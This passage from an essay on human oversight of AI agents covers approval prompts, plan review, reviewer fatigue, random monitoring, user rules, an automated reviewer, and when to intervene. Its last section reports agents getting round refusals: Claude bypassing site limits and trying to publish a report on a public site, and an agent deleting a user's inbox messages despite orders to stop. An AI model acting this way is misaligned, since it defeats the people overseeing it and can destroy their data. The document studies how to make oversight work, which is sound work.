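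People also needed different knowledge to judge the requests. Yan's interface described actions in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and anyone can judge whether they asked for a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. A command that an expert would recognize as clearly dangerous can mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the syntax. A lack of knowledge may also be why He and colleagues found such low rates even though half of their plans were flawed. To see what was wrong with the currency plan, participants had to remember how the agent converted steps into actions.

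Finally, the researchers defined "bad" differently. Yan counted an action as bad if the assigned task didn't call for it. Participants refused 79% of the requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the requests to call the airport and confirm the flight. Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. The catch rate *d* should count only actions that the supervisor would reject if they understood them, so 60% could be too low an estimate of *d*. The average also depends on which actions the researcher included, and more requests like the airport call would have lowered it.

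How often people catch errors varies by agent, so a developer who wants to know how well people will supervise a particular product has to plant errors in it at a realistic frequency and count both the errors people stop and the good actions they block.

### Whether plans get more scrutiny than actions

There is good reason to expect people to review plans more carefully than individual actions, because plans are rarer and their meaning is clearer. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, while a long task may need only one plan. A user can easily tell whether they want to "delete last year's backups", but the command that does this may show only a folder path and a few letters.

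Checking before the agent starts is also better timed, because changes take little effort then and the user is still thinking about the task. Once the agent is running, a wrong step can look temporary. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants overlooked where an error began because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

However, the gap between 39% and 3% could arise even if users don't scrutinize plans more closely than commands. The developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often sent small changes straight to the agent and asked for plans when the work was large, unfamiliar or sensitive, so those plans may contain more to object to. Users may also be more reluctant to reject a command they have doubts about, because that can leave the agent stuck, whereas rejecting a plan usually leads to a better draft.

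However, six of the ten practitioners in the same interviews skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved quickly through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. That can be sensible when the code is easy to undo, but another practitioner skipped a section of a plan and later estimated that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. A third had grown so used to confirming the agent's requests that they hit "Enter, Enter, Enter" without talking the plan through.

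Careful reading also can't reveal every flaw. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examined 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful of two plans. In one, the preferred plan relied on a single web search, which failed and led to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches and worked every time. Both plans looked reasonable, and users learned which was better only by carrying them out. Checking actions or results may catch flaws like this better than reading the plan closely.

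An experiment could test whether people scrutinize plans more closely than permission prompts. Developers would write down their requirements, for example that the agent must keep the old log files, and then work on copies of their own projects. In each session, the researchers would plant one violation of these requirements. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, it would appear as a step in a plan, and for the other half as a command in a permission prompt. The software would intercept the action, so no one would lose files.

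Within each half, some participants would see the violation on their first review and others on their fiftieth. If people caught more violations in plans than in actions on the first review but not on the fiftieth, the advantage of plans in practice would come largely from people reviewing them less often. Another group would see the plan's wording, "delete the old log files", in a prompt just before the action. Comparing this group with the people who saw the raw command would measure the effect of wording, and comparing it with the people who saw the plan would measure the effect of seeing the step earlier and in context.

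The researchers would also have to count how many acceptable plans and commands each group rejected, since people may be more willing to reject plans than commands. Each group would need about 200 people to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 25%. That is a large study, but Anthropic's trial had enough participants for five such groups.

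## Choosing what a person reviews, and what an objection changes

An agent can send its user more approval requests than they can read carefully. Each harmless request leaves the user with less attention for the next, so asking more often doesn't necessarily stop more bad actions. Someone, usually the developer, has to choose which plans and actions a person should see and which a rule or another model can decide on.

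### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this problem. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%:

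reliability at request *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fiftieth request and a 20% chance from the sixty-fifth onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software. Turan labeled 83 of them too risky to run without approval. The guard lets dangerous actions through itself if it sends the reviewer too few, but sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones.

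| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer does worse because each harmless request that arrives before a dangerous one tires the reviewer, who is then less likely to catch the danger. Reviewing a dangerous action always helps, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding the others afterwards would do no harm in this model. An agent that asks for approval as it works can't put its actions in that order, but an agent that submits a plan can list its riskiest steps at the top.

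These percentages come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, and with such a curve, a best share below 100% is unsurprising. The actions were also far more dangerous than those in an ordinary working day. Whether an action is dangerous is partly a matter of opinion. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

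The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but the testers in Anthropic's trial stopped only about 17% of planted commands early in a session. If reviewers miss that many even when fresh, protecting them from fatigue will help much less than the table suggests.

### Checking only some of the plans

A supervisor can also save time by checking plans at random. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019), in *To Monitor Or Not*, worked out how often a supervisor has to check a robot that would rather take a shortcut. The robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips down a long corridor, or carry both on one tray and risk spilling coffee on the parcel. The robot doesn't know whether its supervisor accepts the tray or considers it unsafe. The supervisor can check the plan, watch the delivery, or do neither.

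If the supervisor objects to the tray, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When the supervisor always checks, the robot makes two trips, so the checks are a waste of time. But if the supervisor then stops checking, the robot uses the tray, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The solution is to check unpredictably, but often enough that the robot gains nothing by using the tray.

In the paper's example, two trips cost the robot 17.8 in planning and effort. The tray costs it 13.54 if nobody looks, and 23.54 if the supervisor sees the plan and rejects it. If the supervisor checks a share *q* of the plans, the robot prefers two trips when

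13.54 + 10*q* > 17.8

so the supervisor has to check about 43% of the plans. Each check costs them 0.95, which makes an average of about 0.4 per delivery. Watching deliveries is a stronger deterrent, because a robot that the supervisor stops halfway has also wasted its effort, and watching a third of them would be enough. But watching costs 8 each time, or about 2.6 per delivery on average, so checking plans is much cheaper.

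Sengupta and colleagues also asked 32 engineering students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exams for pay. The best choice was to monitor for about 20 minutes. In the first round, 18 students monitored for longer than necessary, five came close to the best choice, and nine monitored too little, so the robot took the risky option. Over five rounds with feedback, most of them moved closer to the best choice.

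Random checks work in this game because they deter the robot, which has to know roughly how often the supervisor looks and lose something when the supervisor stops it. Deterrence could also work on an agent that has learned to save effort. But the Amsterdam agent proposes the 06:00 flight because it doesn't know that the user dislikes early starts, and it would do so however often the user checked. If its mistakes are honest, checking 43% of its plans can stop at most 43% of the bad ones.

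### Rules written in advance

Users can also make some decisions before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic review might come too late to prevent harm. They propose that the user write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask, then revise these after inspecting what the agent did. The user still decides individual cases when those conditions require the agent to ask.

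Rules can also express aims that are hard to see in any single action. Baum and colleagues cite the example of a self-driving car that can brake and merge correctly throughout a trip and still ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Their argument is philosophical and does not show how well people write such rules.

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 everyday users, who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

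| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then the user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. They also blocked less than the automated reviewer did, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, because participants had to set them first.

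Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled very little. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (67%), compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action. Some of this gap could be due to selection, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts from it. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreaching actions in the rules group went through, even counting those that "never" rules blocked.

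We can't tell from the study why people approved so many requests. Participants may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything serious. They may also have chosen "ask" because they didn't know what requests to expect. Both private-information requests were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People were also inconsistent. In 24 of 56 cases, they approved overreach that they had earlier said the agent should never commit.

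Participants probably welcomed some of the overreach they approved, since all 31 people in the rules group whom the agent asked about calling the airport said yes. The day was also simulated, with no real money or data at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the originally randomised sample gave a similar result.

Programmers seem to make the opposite mistake. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Almost all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. Such a broad "allow" rule leaves the decision to the agent instead of postponing it, as an "ask" rule does.

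Narrower rules could avoid both problems. Yan suggests that an interface could learn them from repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the interface could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. The Amsterdam user could set a rule that the agent must never book a departure before 07:00. This would correct the one thing the agent gets wrong and leave it free to buy other tickets.

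### An automated reviewer in the user's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model stands in for the user and reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags.

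The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes the results of commands, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's request. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

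The reviewer has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing checks on shared systems. The reviewer also has to judge what the user authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project), and the agent might start deleting them from the shared server. The reviewer should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

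Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

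The low rate of false blocks matters as much as the catch rate. If 2% of actions are bad, and good and bad actions are worth +10 and −30, this reviewer adds 0.6 × 0.83 − 9.8 × 0.004 ≈ 0.46 per action, while human review lost 0.21 per action by the same calculation. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of actions. It may understate the reviewer's advantage, since a false block usually only means the agent has to retry.

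The flagged sessions described earlier show the same pattern, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Anthropic rated harm from 0 to 10 and counted 7 or above as serious, a range that includes deleting rows from a live database. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate of harm at every level of severity.

But these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems also flag attempts that auto mode then blocks, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. So the figures don't show how much harm each mode allows per hour of work.

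The best argument for an automated reviewer is that most permission prompts concern dangers it can recognise without knowing the user, and it doesn't get tired. But it checks for danger and general intent, not one person's taste. It would allow the payment for the 06:00 flight, which fits the user's request and endangers nothing. The reviewer also can't see the search results, which included a 09:00 flight. Hiding the results protects it from manipulation but also removes information it would need to judge the choice.

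Replacing permission prompts with a model loses little here, because a prompt wouldn't have shown the user the 09:00 flight either. Replacing the user's review of the plan would lose much more. The user can help the automated reviewer by stating their preferences, because it reads their messages and could notice that a 06:00 flight conflicts with "not before seven". They can keep some decisions for themselves by setting an explicit "ask" rule, which still produces a prompt in auto mode, according to *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

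### What an objection can do

A user who objects to a plan or an action has several options, and some demand more knowledge than others:

| Response | In the Amsterdam case | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Reject the 06:00 flight and let the agent plan again | That the plan is wrong |
| Edit the plan | Add that the flight must leave after 07:00 | Which part is wrong |
| Substitute an action | Make the agent buy the 09:00 ticket instead | A better action |
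| Take over | Book the ticket in the agent's browser | How to finish the task |
| Stop | End the run with nothing booked | That going on is worse than stopping |

In the off-switch game, a refusal ends the task and is worth 0. In practice the agent usually tries again, so a refusal is worth whatever the next attempt is worth. The careful supervisor from the earlier example catches 90% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, which comes to 22% of all plans rejected. The reviewed plan is worth 7.0 on average. If the agent replaces each rejected plan with a new one of the same average quality, and the supervisor reviews that too, the total rises to 7.0 + 0.22 × 7.0 ≈ 8.5, before subtracting the effort of reviewing. A good second attempt also makes a false rejection less harmful. If the agent can only repeat its mistake, the user would do better to edit the plan, take over or stop.

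### When it pays to intervene

It seems natural to call in a person when the agent is likely to fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this is a poor trigger, because the decision should depend on

value of intervening − value of continuing

and the probability of failure concerns only the second term. Suppose every train and flight to Amsterdam is full. The agent will certainly fail, but asking the user helps only if they have another way to attend the meeting. The 06:00 flight is the opposite case. The agent will almost certainly get the user there on time, yet an objection would save them the equivalent of 30 euros, minus the time it takes.

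Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, with small open-weight models as agents. They returned each run to a chosen point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. They then trained monitors to choose among the options using only what was known at that point, and measured regret, the average shortfall between the chosen option and the best one. A success was worth about 1, a failure about −1, and quitting 0.

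A monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51. When the researchers trained it to predict the value of intervening instead, and changed nothing else, its regret fell to 0.09. The failure monitor did badly because it gave the same high scores to situations that called for opposite responses. Among situations scored above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Adjusting the scores so that "70%" means a 70% chance of failure doesn't help, because the situations stay in the same order and no threshold can separate them.

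They also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 as the helper:

| When the agent hands over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| When a monitor trained on the outcomes of intervening recommends it | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The agent therefore completed more tasks with less help. But after subtracting penalties for failure, steps and handovers, the better monitor scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start. The benefit also depends on the quality of the help. On two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening meant having the model check its own answer, regret fell by only 0.02 to 0.03.

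None of these tests used a human helper. A person has to understand the situation before they can help, and some people will approve whatever the agent shows them. Asking such a supervisor to intervene has almost no value, however well the system chooses when to ask. Training data is also harder to collect outside a simulation, because nobody can rerun a real purchase to see what would have happened otherwise.

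Predicting trouble is more useful when the only decision is whether to stop the run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, trained a monitor for a small coding agent on past runs labelled by whether they had needed intervention. The monitor combines simple signals, such as a failed command or a repeated action, and stops the run once enough evidence has built up. It reduced the amount of text the model processed by 34%, but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. Stopping a hopeless run saves the remaining computation even if nobody could have rescued it, whereas a system that calls a person also has to predict whether that person can help.

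### Correcting an agent while it works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether replacing a single action can keep a run from failing. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they refunded customers, cancelled orders, sent emails and corrected stock records. Before each irreversible step, a supervising model saw the run so far and could replace the step with another. It could make only one replacement per run, and it didn't know whether the run would fail.

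To measure the effect of the replacement, the researchers had the agent finish the task five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action. They subtracted the success rate after the original action from the rate after the replacement, so the supervisor got no credit when the agent would have recovered anyway.

Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. On the failing runs, the five supervisors raised the success rate by about 31 to 46 percentage points. They also interfered with between one and eight of the 25 runs heading for success, without measurable harm. The net gain was 18 to 29 points per run after subtracting 5 points for each interruption.

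Real agents fail less often than these did, which makes false alarms more important. If only 2% of runs were heading for failure and the supervisors performed as they did in the test, the supervisor with two false alarms in 25 runs would gain about 0.4 points per run. The supervisor with eight would lose about 1 point per run, because its interruptions would lose more points than its rescues gained. Both false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, so the break-even point is uncertain.

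Supervising live also differs from explaining a failure afterwards. When GPT-6.1 Sol could see a whole run and that it had failed, it was among the better models at choosing a correction. On the same runs, its live corrections were 14.5 points less effective. Most of these live corrections told the agent to read a document or an order, often early in the run, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other supervisors more often corrected the pending action. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between live and later corrections, so this weakness may be specific to one model.

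A substitution can make things worse as well as better. In one run, the agent's email to a customer was missing something. Seven models with hindsight chose to replace the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five without the change. Another model increased a refund one step earlier, and success fell from three attempts in five to none. Human supervisors can also do harm, as when participants in the study by He and colleagues made correct plans worse by editing them.

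All the supervisors were models, and every task had a correct outcome that a program could check. The test therefore shows how well a supervisor can repair mistakes, but not how well a person can impose a preference that the agent doesn't know about.

### After a refusal

Rejecting a planned action helps only if the agent then refrains from it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

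If the agent uses workarounds to do a share *w* of what the supervisor refuses, review adds only (1 − *w*) times as much value, before subtracting the effort of reviewing. For the careful supervisor, whose review adds 5.0, a *w* of 0.3 would reduce this to 3.5.

A refusal is effective only if software outside the agent enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. The instruction was only text for the agent to follow, and nothing blocked the deletions. By contrast, a Claude Code rule that denies a tool works even if the agent ignores the user's instructions, because the software blocks the call.

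The refusal also has to cover other ways of producing the same effect. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. If software had blocked only one upload command, the agent could have used another. The same problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. Anthropic therefore has the automated reviewer check the task before the first agent hands it over.

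When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed, or ends the run if it is unattended. This limits how many variations an agent can try to get a blocked action through.

A refusal can also block too much. If the user rejects the 06:00 flight and the software then blocks all payments to airlines, the agent can't buy the 09:00 ticket either. The software would avoid this by enforcing the user's reason, "not before seven", as the rule.
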